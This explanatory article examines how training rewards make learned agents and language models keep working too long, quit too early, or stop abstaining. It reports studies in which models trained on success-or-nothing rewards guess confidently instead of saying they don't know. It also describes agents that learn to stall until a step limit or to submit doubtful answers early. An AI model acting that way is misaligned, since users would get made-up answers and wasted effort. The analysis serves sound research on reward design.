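# How training rewards make learned agents persist too long or quit too early

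## Work out when the agent ought to stop

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring the result with a number, and adjusting the program to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have long used it to build programs that play board games, and more recently to train language models that solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software tools.

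Many of these tasks have no natural length. A language model looking for a bug can always run one more test, and one working on a proof can always try another approach. At some point it has to submit an answer or give up, and in most training set-ups nobody tells it when. It learns when to stop from its rewards, and it may learn to keep working on a hopeless task or to drop one it was about to solve. Calling either an error requires a standard for when stopping would have been sensible. That standard depends on the task and on the time and resources that further work would take, not on how the agent was trained.

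### How reward trains an agent

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the opening instruction to the last action. It consists of steps, such as a move in a game, a call to a tool or a single token (a word or a fragment of one). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next step given everything that has happened so far, usually expressed as probabilities over the possible steps. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the policy as the model's distribution over the next token.

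The reward is a number the designer assigns to what happens, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for anything else. The value of a situation is the agent's expected total reward from there to the end of the episode. Value also depends on the agent's policy, since a better mathematician is more likely to complete a half-finished proof. If the only reward is a 1 or 0 given at the end, value is the probability of success.

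In policy-gradient training, the agent makes many attempts, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with a baseline. The difference is called the advantage. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in above-baseline attempts more probable and the steps in below-baseline attempts less probable.

Older methods trained a second network to supply the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the attempts serve as one another's baseline. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of attempt i is

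A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, that one gets +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias in the method: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts agree.

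*OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on group size and how the standard deviation is computed. In the first example, dividing by seven instead of eight lowers 1.73 to 1.62. Programmers also add a small constant to the denominator because the standard deviation is zero when all rewards in a group are identical. Every advantage in such a group is then zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later applied the method at larger scale to a language model for reasoning.

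When the reward comes only at the end of an episode, every token in the episode gets the same advantage. An agent that takes nine sensible steps and then quits too early receives one score for all ten steps, so it can learn when to stop only by comparing whole episodes.

### What the agent can choose, and when it should stop

At each step the agent can continue, submit (end the episode and claim success), or quit (end it without that claim). In some set-ups it can also ask for help by passing the task to a person or a stronger model. Davidov and colleagues treat quitting and asking for help as a single action. Their agent can output a special token that halts its work, and it gets a fixed reward for doing so, which represents the value of the fallback.

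A rational agent continues only while the expected gain exceeds what its operator gives up by continuing. The gain is the added chance of success multiplied by the value of success. The operator gives up computing, money and waiting time, and also the fallback if continuing means losing it. These losses are real whether or not the designer subtracts anything for them in training. Much of the trouble with learned stopping starts with the difference between the actual losses and the penalties used in training.

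An agent can make two kinds of stopping error. Over-persistence is continuing past the stopping point set by the rule. A false quit, called a false resignation in games, is giving up on a task that the agent would have solved with an acceptable amount of resources. Over-persistence depends on what the agent could have known at the time, but a false quit depends on how the episode would have turned out, so an agent can follow the rule exactly and still commit false quits.

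Language models may already persist too long. Davidov and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which incorrect reasoning tended to run longer than correct reasoning. This is weak evidence on its own, since hard problems would produce long answers and wrong answers even from an agent that always stopped at the right time.

### An example with some impossible tasks

A small model illustrates the rule. An agent faces a stream of tasks, 80% of them solvable and 20% infeasible, meaning that no agent could complete them as stated. The agent cannot tell at the start which kind it has. Each step on a solvable task succeeds with probability h = 0.1, regardless of earlier steps, while no step on an infeasible task succeeds. Success adds 1 to the agent's reward, each step subtracts c = 0.02, and quitting adds nothing. The agent recognises success and submits immediately.

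This is essentially an old problem. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* includes an exercise, based on a 1967 paper by Chew, about a searcher who incurs a penalty for each look for an object that may or may not be in a box.

Every failed step is evidence that the task is infeasible. The odds that it is solvable start at 4 to 1. A solvable task survives a step unsolved with probability 0.9 and an infeasible one with probability 1, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.9. After n failed steps:

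odds = 4 × 0.9ⁿ

belief = odds / (1 + odds)

The belief that the task is solvable starts at 80% and falls to 58% after ten failures and 33% after twenty. The next step succeeds with probability belief × h and carries a penalty of c, so it is worth taking as long as the belief is above c/h, which is 20%. After 26 failures the belief is 20.5% and the next step has an expected gain of 0.0205, slightly more than the penalty. After 27 failures the belief is 18.9% and the expected gain is 0.0189, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should stop.

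That calculation looks only one step ahead, which is enough here because the belief can only fall. If the 28th step is not worth taking, neither is the 29th, because the agent would reach it only after one more failure. Chow and Robbins named problems of this kind monotone in 1961, and *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* contains a proof that looking one step ahead is optimal in any monotone problem with a last possible step.

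The result also holds when the agent does not know h. If it is unsure how quickly solvable tasks can be solved, each failure makes it think the task is more likely to be slow or infeasible, so the chance that the next step succeeds still falls. The stopping point may change, but the one-step comparison is still the right way to find it.

### When the outlook can improve

In real tasks, a failed test may come with an error message that reveals the bug, which gives the agent good reason to be more hopeful after the failure than before it. The problem is then no longer monotone, and looking only one step ahead can lead to the wrong decision. The textbook chapter gives a simple example in which the reward for stopping is 1 immediately, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps and 0 from then on. A searcher who looks only one step ahead takes the 1 and misses the 2 they would get by looking further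 ahead and waiting.

The difficulty often comes from learning. In *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), the one-step rule is optimal when the searcher knows the distribution of possible finds, but not always when the searcher has to learn it, because a new observation can make another look more valuable. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) gives an exact example, in which a player tries to stop on the last success in a series without knowing how likely successes are. In one early state, the one-step rule rates stopping and continuing equally. A player who breaks ties by stopping therefore stops there, with a 5/14 chance of having won, although continuing would have been better.

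An agent that calculates correctly but looks only one step ahead will sometimes quit too early but never too late. If looking one step ahead favours continuing, then continuing is optimal, so the agent can only be wrong when it decides to stop.

An agent with several approaches to a task also has to distinguish between giving up on one approach and giving up on the task. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* is about searching for an object hidden in one of several boxes. When the reward is the same wherever the object is found, the best move is always either to search the box with the highest chance of discovery per unit of cost or to stop.

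Davidov and colleagues' agent looks much further than one step ahead, quitting when its value, the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, drops below the worth of the fallback. They estimate that chance with a small network that reads the language model's internal activations. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the rule discarded 90% of attempts, 64% of the remainder were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a single fixed point. So on problems with checkable answers, the belief about success that a stopping rule needs seems to be at least partly recoverable from a model's activations.

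But their rule calculates the value of continuing as if the agent could not quit later, which can make that value too low. Suppose the next step will reveal whether success is certain or impossible, with even odds of each, and the fallback is worth 0.6. Going on to the end is worth 0.5, so an agent following the rule quits and gets 0.6. An agent that takes the one step and then decides gets 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average. Davidov and colleagues prove their rule optimal only for a language model that already makes the best possible choice at every token, which leaves nothing for a further step to reveal. For ordinary models, they prove only that the rule does at least as well as never quitting.

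The same mistake has a severe effect in the running example. Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 steps per episode and compares quitting now with continuing until it succeeds or the budget runs out. It will quit after five failures, while it still estimates a 70% chance that the task is solvable, because it counts the penalty for up to 95 further steps as if it could not stop sooner. The rational stopping rule has to treat continuing as including the option to stop later.

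### What each error costs

Consider an agent that gives up after N failed steps. On a solvable task it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ and takes 10 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ) steps on average, for a net value of 0.8 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ). On an infeasible task it loses 0.02 × N. Weighting the two by 80% and 20% gives

net value per task = 0.64 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ) − 0.004 × N

| Gives up after | Share of all tasks solved | Share of solvable tasks abandoned | Average steps | Net value |
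|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | 32.8% | 59.0% | 4.3 | 0.24 |
| 10 failures | 52.1% | 34.9% | 7.2 | 0.38 |
| 20 failures | 70.3% | 12.2% | 11.0 | 0.48 |
| 27 failures | 75.3% | 5.8% | 12.9 | 0.49 |
| 40 failures | 78.8% | 1.5% | 15.9 | 0.47 |
| 100 failures (full budget) | 80.0% | under 0.01% | 28.0 | 0.24 |

The agent that never quits before its budget runs out has the highest success rate, but its net value is less than half that of the agent that stops at 27. It takes about 15 more steps per task and solves 4.7 more tasks per hundred, or roughly 324 extra steps for each additional success. At 0.02 per step, those steps subtract about 6.5 from net value, while the success adds only 1. Quitting after five failures is almost exactly as bad, although the two agents appear to behave in opposite ways.

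The curve is fairly flat near its peak. An agent that stops anywhere between 20 and 40 failures loses at most 0.025 compared with the best rule, so a learned agent that stops at step 24 or step 31 is fine, and only large departures from the best rule matter.

Even at the best stopping point, the agent abandons 5.8% of solvable tasks. These are false quits, since finishing each task would have taken ten more steps on average, for a penalty of 0.2, and earned a reward of 1. Stopping is still the right choice because the agent cannot distinguish these tasks from the infeasible ones, and continuing with all of them would add more in penalties than it would earn in rewards. Someone who reran the abandoned tasks without a limit would find that 18.9% were solvable and might wrongly conclude that the agent gives up too easily. A false quit is therefore not always a mistake in the stopping rule, and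 a count of false quits is hard to interpret without knowing how many the rational rule would have produced.

A learned agent has only its episodes and the rewards its designer chose for them. It is not given the numbers 0.8, 0.1 and 0.02, and it does not do this calculation. The rewards may leave out a penalty for each step or count a false claim of success as a real one, and the training may include no way to quit. The remaining question is which of these training choices make the agent stop earlier or later than step 27.

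## See what a success-or-nothing reward teaches

The simplest reward is a binary outcome reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. It requires only a way to tell success from failure, such as the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for code. But it leaves out all the losses that made stopping sensible in the running example.

### Why quitting never pays

Suppose an agent partway through a task would succeed with probability p if it continued. Quitting earns 0, and continuing earns p on average. Continuing is therefore better whenever the agent has any chance of success, and the two options tie when p is zero. In decision theory, this means continuing weakly dominates quitting.

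In the running example, a binary reward sets the step penalty c to zero. The belief threshold c/h is then also zero, so the agent no longer stops at 27 failures. After 100 failures, it estimates the chance that the task is solvable at about 1 in 9,400, which is enough to justify another step when steps carry no penalty.

The operator still pays for the steps. Under the binary reward, an agent that works until its 100-step budget runs out scores higher than one that stops after 27 failures, even though stopping after 27 has about twice the net value. Training the second agent on the binary reward would raise its score while making it less useful.

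If the agent correctly estimates that a task is infeasible (p = 0), continuing and quitting earn the same reward. Its choice then depends on habits it learned from other tasks.

### What a group of attempts teaches

A learned agent gets these incentives through advantages. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the two successes each had an advantage of +1.73 and the other six attempts each had −0.58. Those six might include wrong answers, attempts that ran out of steps, and quits. They all earned 0, so they all get the same advantage, even if one saved ninety steps by quitting.

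Suppose three of the eight attempts quit and five continued, two of them successfully. The attempts that quit have an average advantage of −0.58. The attempts that continued have an average of +0.35, because the two successes outweigh the three failures. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to continue, even though most of the attempts that continued failed.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of every other attempt, quits included |
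|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The penalty for quitting grows with the success rate. This is partly reasonable, since a quit on a task the agent usually solves is probably a false quit. But the last column is never positive, so no mix of results can make the agent more likely to quit.

If all eight attempts fail, the agent learns nothing from the group, even though these are the tasks on which it most needs to learn to quit. It learns about quitting only from tasks it sometimes solves, and on those, training discourages quitting. A language model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so this habit of continuing is likely to carry over to hopeless ones.

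### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In question answering, a model quits by saying that it doesn't know, and a success-or-nothing reward gives it the same incentive not to quit. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the reward, while "I don't know" has none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

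They also prove a general version. Their binary grader gives 1 to at least one possible response and 0 to all others, including every abstention. The test-taker does not know which responses score 1 but has beliefs about it. Whatever those beliefs are, at least one answer has a positive chance of scoring 1, so abstaining is never optimal. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the one for agents because it assumes that a correct answer exists. On a question with no correct answer, guessing and abstaining both score 0.

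Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They liken models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model must fix a software problem and gets credit only if its changes pass the tests.

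A benchmark is not a training reward, so this doesn't directly show what models learn. In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. To illustrate the problem, they had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if a model's two answers were inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, this method produced fewer wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

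That experiment demonstrates the incentive but doesn't measure how developers respond to it. Developers don't always follow the incentive. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is slightly less accurate than its older o4-mini on the same questions, but it abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

### What happened when researchers trained on the binary reward

Better evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on 19,200 factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. Each model attempted every question eight times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and training used group-relative advantages. Most of the paper is about a more elaborate reward that gives credit for some abstentions, but this binary reward is one of the comparisons.

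| Model | | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | after training | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | after training | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Both models stopped abstaining altogether. Llama stopped early in training, and its accuracy kept rising afterwards. It ended up with fewer wrong answers than before, so the binary reward did some good, but Llama still answered 43.7% of questions incorrectly instead of abstaining.

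Qwen's result is more worrying because it had abstained on about a third of the questions before training. Training raised its share of correct answers by 14.0 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 18.5. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, Llama's net score per hundred questions improves from −16.6 to +12.6, while Qwen's worsens from −21.5 to −26.0. Qwen's training was worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 76% of the benefit from a correct one.

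The habit also carried over to other kinds of questions. After training, neither model abstained on general-knowledge, biomedical or school science questions, although the training set contained none of the datasets those questions came from. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, Llama's abstention rate fell from 2.1% to zero, and its share of correct answers also fell, from 64.3% to 63.2%.

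Llama also stopped abstaining when Gao and colleagues trained it to imitate the correct answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and it answered only 40.0% of questions correctly. A model that sees only answers during training may stop abstaining whatever the training method. The binary-reward result is still informative, because the model was free to abstain in that experiment and learned not to.

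The loss of abstention can be hard to reverse. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on the binary reward first, then switched to one that gave credit for abstaining when no attempt in the group was correct. The model still never abstained, because by then it was producing no abstentions during training for the new reward to reinforce.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same pattern on logic puzzles. With no penalty for errors, a small model almost never used its option to say "I don't know", although it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.

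### Reasoning training and questions without answers

Developers often use rewards for checkable answers to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how such training affects abstention. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much medicine to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. They also took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted the information needed to solve them.

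The main comparison is between two reasoning models and the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B is based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 on Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions where a model should abstain, the reasoning models did so less often, with an average drop of 24%. The drop also appeared in maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When a problem left out necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and then solved the problem.

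This is weaker evidence about rewards than it first appears, because neither reasoning model went through reinforcement learning. Developers trained both to imitate written-out reasoning. The first model imitated DeepSeek-R1, which did learn from rewards. The drop could come from the reward used to train the model being imitated, from the choice of examples, or from the practice of always ending with an answer.

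A smaller comparison in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. It used Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, when the model imitated good responses and then learned from people's preferences between responses. It got worse after the third, which used reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following tasks with checkable results. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter versions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found a larger effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, where standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusal rate by more than 80%.

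The models must have acquired their habit of answering while training on other problems, as the group calculation would predict. The reward on the test questions themselves can't explain these results, because guessing and abstaining would both earn 0 on a question with no correct answer.

The models seem to retain some ability to recognise these questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which remained definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had some internal grasp of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often. So the training may have damaged the models' decisions to abstain more than their ability to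 recognise when they should.

AbstentionBench also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with 2026 models yet. GPT-5-mini abstains readily, which is a reason not to assume that every later reasoning model has the same problem.

### From single answers to long tasks

The dominance argument applies to tasks of any length, because it uses only the reward at the end. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also covers models with access to search, because binary grading still favours a guess when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. But the experiments provide much less evidence about agents that act over many steps. Gao and colleagues capped answers to factual questions at 64 tokens, with no reasoning beforehand. The models in AbstentionBench could reason for thousands of tokens but had to produce only one response.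 None of these experiments measured how long an agent would keep working on a hopeless task.

The problem may be worse in long tasks. A wrong answer to a factual question takes about as much computation as "I don't know", whereas an agent that doesn't quit may run for hours. It can waste effort both by continuing to work and by submitting something that will probably fail. If steps carry no penalty and the reward is binary, the agent's best plan is to work for as long as this might improve its chances, then submit its best guess.

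Long tasks also give an agent more chances to quit. An agent with a 1% chance of quitting at each step would quit in 63% of 100-step episodes. Early in training, groups would therefore contain many quits, and each one that shared a group with a success would have a negative advantage. But this advantage applies to every token in the episode, and the decision to quit may be one among thousands. Training would therefore discourage quitting, but it is unclear how quickly a long-running agent would stop doing it.

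### When persistence is worth having

A developer might reply that they want persistence. Llama's accuracy rose by 17.6 percentage points after training on the binary reward. In research or mathematics, one solution after many failures may be worth far more than the computing it took.

Persistence also helps the agent learn. Suppose it would solve a hard task in 2% of attempts if it never quit. A group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one success. If the agent quits half of its attempts before making progress, that chance falls to 8%, and the training program has about half as many chances to reinforce a solution. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore recommend low error penalties for tasks where exploration matters, and Gao and colleagues use the binary reward on half of the data in the first stage of their method.

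These are good reasons to persist longer, but they rarely justify persisting indefinitely. Suppose the penalty per step in the running example were a hundredth as large, so that success was worth 5,000 steps instead of 50. The rational agent would still stop, but after 73 failures instead of 27.

A binary reward cannot distinguish between these two situations because it does not penalize steps. It suits tasks where extra steps matter little and a wrong submission does little harm. In other tasks, the agent has no reason to stop before it reaches the designer's step limit, so that limit ends up determining when it stops.

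## Set the step budget and score the runs it cuts off

A step budget is the maximum number of actions, tokens or moves a designer allows in one episode. Every training set-up needs one, because an agent that never stopped would never earn a reward.

### What the budget does when steps are free

With a binary reward, the agent in the running example uses its whole budget on every task it doesn't solve. The table compares three budgets. Net value still subtracts 0.02 per step.

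| Budget | Tasks solved | Episodes that hit the limit | Share of those that were solvable | Average steps in a successful episode | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.1% | 47.9% | 58% | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| 27 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 19% | 8.3 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.24 |

With a budget of 27 steps, an agent that never quits behaves exactly like the rational agent. A designer who knew the right stopping point could set the limit there.

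This works only because all the tasks look alike to the agent. Suppose it could recognise some tasks as quick (if solvable, each step succeeds with probability 0.3) and others as slow (probability 0.05). With the other numbers unchanged, it should give up on the quick ones after 12 failed steps and on the slow ones after 35. A budget of 27 is wrong for both, and the binary reward gives the agent no reason to stop at 12.

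The table also shows why comparing the lengths of failed and successful runs is a risky way to diagnose over-persistence. Every failed run lasts for the whole budget. With a budget of 27, failed runs are more than three times as long as successful ones, even though the agent stops at the best possible point. With a budget of 100, they are ten times as long, and most of the extra length is waste. It is better to take all the runs that reached a given step and count how many later succeeded. After ten failures, 58% of the remaining tasks are still solvable, so it makes sense to continue, but after 27 failures it no longer does.

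### When extra steps do harm

In real tasks, an agent may not know that it has succeeded, and may spoil its work by continuing. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a report on training a coding agent of that name, describes agents that stumble on a correct fix without knowing it. An agent might do so within ten steps and then patch random files.

Irrelevant information in a long context may also mislead a language model, as Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *CaRT*. To train models to stop at the right point, they looked for places in written-out maths reasoning where answering immediately succeeded more often than thinking further.

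Suppose that each extra step has a 5% chance of repairing a wrong solution and a 2% chance of breaking a correct one, and that the agent notices neither. With more steps, its chance of being right drifts towards 5/(5 + 2), or 71%, wherever it started. Fifty more steps would improve a draft with a 40% chance of being right to 71%, but would reduce one with a 90% chance to 72%. The agent should submit the second draft immediately, even if the reward is binary and doesn't penalize extra steps.

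When steps carry no penalty, the whole budget is worth using only if the agent can preserve its best work. It could save a copy of each promising version, provided it can tell which one is best.

### Why a cut-off differs from an ending

An episode can end because of something in the task, such as checkmate or a submitted answer, or because the agent ran out of budget, which is called truncation. We can't tell from a truncated run alone whether the agent would have finished with a larger budget.

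*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for having a time limit. Some tasks, such as a timed exam, include a limit. Others have none, and the designer adds one only to restart the agent often and give it varied experience. The two cases need different value targets, which are the numbers towards which training moves the estimated value of a situation.

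If the limit belongs to the task:

target = r at every ending, including a cut-off

target = r + γ × v(next situation, steps left) otherwise

If the limit is only a training device:

target = r at a true ending

target = r + γ × v(next situation) otherwise, including at a cut-off

Here r is the reward for the latest step, v is the current estimate of value, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, as in the running example, later rewards count in full. Bootstrapping means using an estimate in place of rewards the agent hasn't yet received.

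Developers of language models often use a third treatment, leaving truncated runs out of the update. The choice of treatment makes a large difference in the running example, for instance when the reward is binary, steps carry no penalty and the budget is 10 steps.

| Treatment of a cut-off run | Target at the cut-off | Learned value at the start of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as a failure | 0 | 0.52 |
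| Leave it out | none | 1.00 |
| Use a correct estimate | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The first value is right if the 10-step limit is real, and the third is right if the agent will later have unlimited steps. The second is never right, because this agent submits only when it has succeeded, so dropping the runs that were cut off leaves only successes.

### Scoring a cut-off as failure

If running out of budget earns 0, an agent scores better on average by submitting a doubtful answer before the limit, just as it does by guessing instead of saying "I don't know". The agent learns to finish in time, but also to claim success for work it has little reason to trust.

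This treatment also penalizes sound work. In the running example with a budget of 10, most cut-off runs were on solvable tasks, and the agent was right to keep working on them. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training reasoning models, describes this as noise in the reward, because good reasoning can lose points for its length alone.

One of its remedies is a penalty for answers that approach the length limit. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at the hard limit of 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. This is in effect a per-step penalty that starts late. When the developers added it to a training run on competition mathematics, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American contest, rose from 38 to 41.

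*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a coding agent, counting turns instead of tokens. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while the coding agent gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the same maximum penalty is twice as large for the coding agent relative to the difference between success and failure.

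Once an agent reaches the point where the penalty begins, working right up to the limit increases its expected reward under the *DAPO* scheme only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Under the coding agent's reward, it can never do so, because a success on the last permitted turn earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as submitting a wrong patch earlier. The agent's effective budget is therefore shorter than its official one, and it may submit early more often than the designer intended.

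### Leaving cut-off runs out

*DAPO*'s other remedy, overlong filtering, removes truncated answers from the update. It raised the AIME score from 30 to 36, although the developers added their techniques one at a time, and the gain might have been different in another order. Together AI extended the method to agents that use tools. In training, it ignored any run that reached the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout, even if the code would have passed the tests. The agent could earn a reward only by deliberately submitting. In a comparison on a smaller model, this filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward during training.

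The drawback is that training no longer penalizes an agent for running out of steps. If the agent submits a poor draft and fails, training makes that behaviour less likely, but if it keeps working until the limit, the run has no effect on training. The agent then does better by stalling than by submitting a draft with a below-average chance of success.

*VL Norm* (2025) found signs of this when training a small model on an arithmetic puzzle. Overlong filtering produced the longest responses of the methods compared, probably because it removed the penalty for them, and it didn't improve the results. Together AI also reported that its agent took more steps per run as training went on but wrote less at each step. The company interprets this as longer reasoning spread across steps, which may be right, but an agent that had learned to ignore the limit would also take more steps.

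The clearest evidence comes from Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*. They used the older kind of training, in which a second network, called the critic, supplies the baseline. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write programs for 200 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and handled truncated runs in three ways:

- When they kept the truncated runs in all updates, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
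- When they left them out of the updates to both the model and the critic, the reward among finished runs rose, but the share of truncated runs approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.
- When they left them out of the model's updates but still used them to train the critic, they got the highest overall reward and the most stable training of the three.

They also derived why the second method fails. Write R for a run's reward, C for the event that it finishes, and π for the probability that the model produces it. The critic sees only finished runs, so its estimate V approaches E[R | C], the average reward among them. The average update to the model is then

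E[(R − V) ∇log π | C] = ∇E[R | C]

where ∇ is the direction of change in the model's parameters. So training improves the reward among finished runs and nothing else. An agent that finishes 90% of its runs and succeeds in half of those has an overall success rate of 45%. If it finishes only 40% but succeeds in three quarters of them, its overall rate falls to 30%, yet this objective counts the change as an improvement from 50% to 75%.

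Keeping truncated runs in the critic's training restores the incentive to finish within the limit. Suppose half of all runs hit the limit and earn 0, and half of the finished ones succeed and earn 1. A critic trained only on finished runs predicts 0.5, so finishing has an average advantage of zero. If the critic is trained on all runs, it predicts 0.25, and finishing has an average advantage of +0.25. Training then makes finishing more likely, although it never directly penalizes hitting the limit.

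The same reasoning applies to group-relative training, which has no critic. Take a group of eight attempts with two successes, two wrong submissions and four truncated runs. If the program includes the four truncated runs as zeros when it computes the mean and standard deviation, the successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong submissions get −0.58, so the average advantage for submitting is positive. If it drops the four runs first, the advantages are +1 and −1, which average to zero. Both methods could be described as filtering truncated runs, yet they could train agents to behave differently.

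Zhou and colleagues tested the three treatments only on single long answers. They did not measure whether an agent using tools would also drift towards its limit. Even with the most successful treatment, training collapsed in two of three repeated runs on the programming problems. The researchers needed two further changes to the critic's training to get three runs without a collapse.

Whether to filter out truncated runs probably depends on which runs hit the limit. With a budget of 10 in the running example, 58% of truncated runs were on solvable tasks, and scoring them as failures discourages useful work. With a budget of 100, almost all were hopeless, and leaving them out removes the experience that should teach the agent to stop. Evaluations rarely leave out truncated runs. For example, Epoch AI reports results on the DeepSWE coding benchmark (separate from the agent of the same name)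 in which timeouts and overfull contexts count as failures.

### Estimating what would have happened

The third treatment avoids both problems if the estimate is good. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, using the estimated value at each cut-off, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Agents trained to treat the cut-off as a true ending did much worse on tasks of this kind because they had learned to expect no reward after the limit.

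But a bad estimate can reward stalling. If an agent has a 30% chance of being right and the estimator gives unfinished work a value of 0.4, the agent can expect more reward from running out of budget than from submitting. The danger is greatest on hopeless tasks, where a long record of activity may look like progress. Pardo and colleagues point out that the method requires reliable predictions, which require the agent to have explored enough of the situations it might encounter.

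Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, directly tested two estimators while training a chess network on games it played against itself. Each position in a finished game gets the game's result as its label, but a game that reaches the move limit has no result. Braun first estimated the missing result from material, a count of the pieces each side had left. The alternative was a fresh search from the final position, in which the program explores possible continuations and combines the network's evaluations of them.

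To find out which estimate was better, Braun let games continue past the normal limit and compared both with the eventual results. The Brier score measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Stage of training | Material count | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.491 | 0.444 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.388 | 0.193 |

The search's error was only modestly lower than the material count's early on, when the network guiding the search was weaker. At the later checkpoint it was half as large. In games that someone eventually won, the search picked the winner more than 98% of the time at both stages, so the improvement came mostly from changes in how confident it was. These scores compare the two labels and don't show how much stronger the program became by using the better one.

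The system labels an unfinished game with probabilities of a win, draw and loss instead of a definite result. It calculates them from the searched value v, which runs from −1 to 1, by assigning |v| to a win for the favoured side and dividing the rest equally among the three results. A value of 0.7 therefore becomes an 80% chance of a win and 10% each for a draw and a loss.

Errors at the limit can compound, as they did in an earlier version of the program. To stop noisy positions in very long endings from dominating the training data, Braun left late positions out of the main training set and had the program search them less deeply. The network became poor at finishing won games, so more games reached the limit, and their labels came from a shallow search of the preceding position. These unreliable labels made the network even worse at finishing games. At the worst point, 27–32% of games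 hit the limit, and 36–38% of the training positions inherited a label from one of those games.

Braun responded by running a full search at the cut-off and putting late positions back into training. The program recovered, but he had changed several other settings at about the same time, including those for resignation, so we can't credit the recovery to the new labels alone.

Language-model agents have no equally standard way to estimate how an unfinished run would turn out. But a developer could check the estimates as Braun did, by letting a sample of runs continue past the limit and comparing their outcomes with the estimates.

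### Telling the agent how much budget remains

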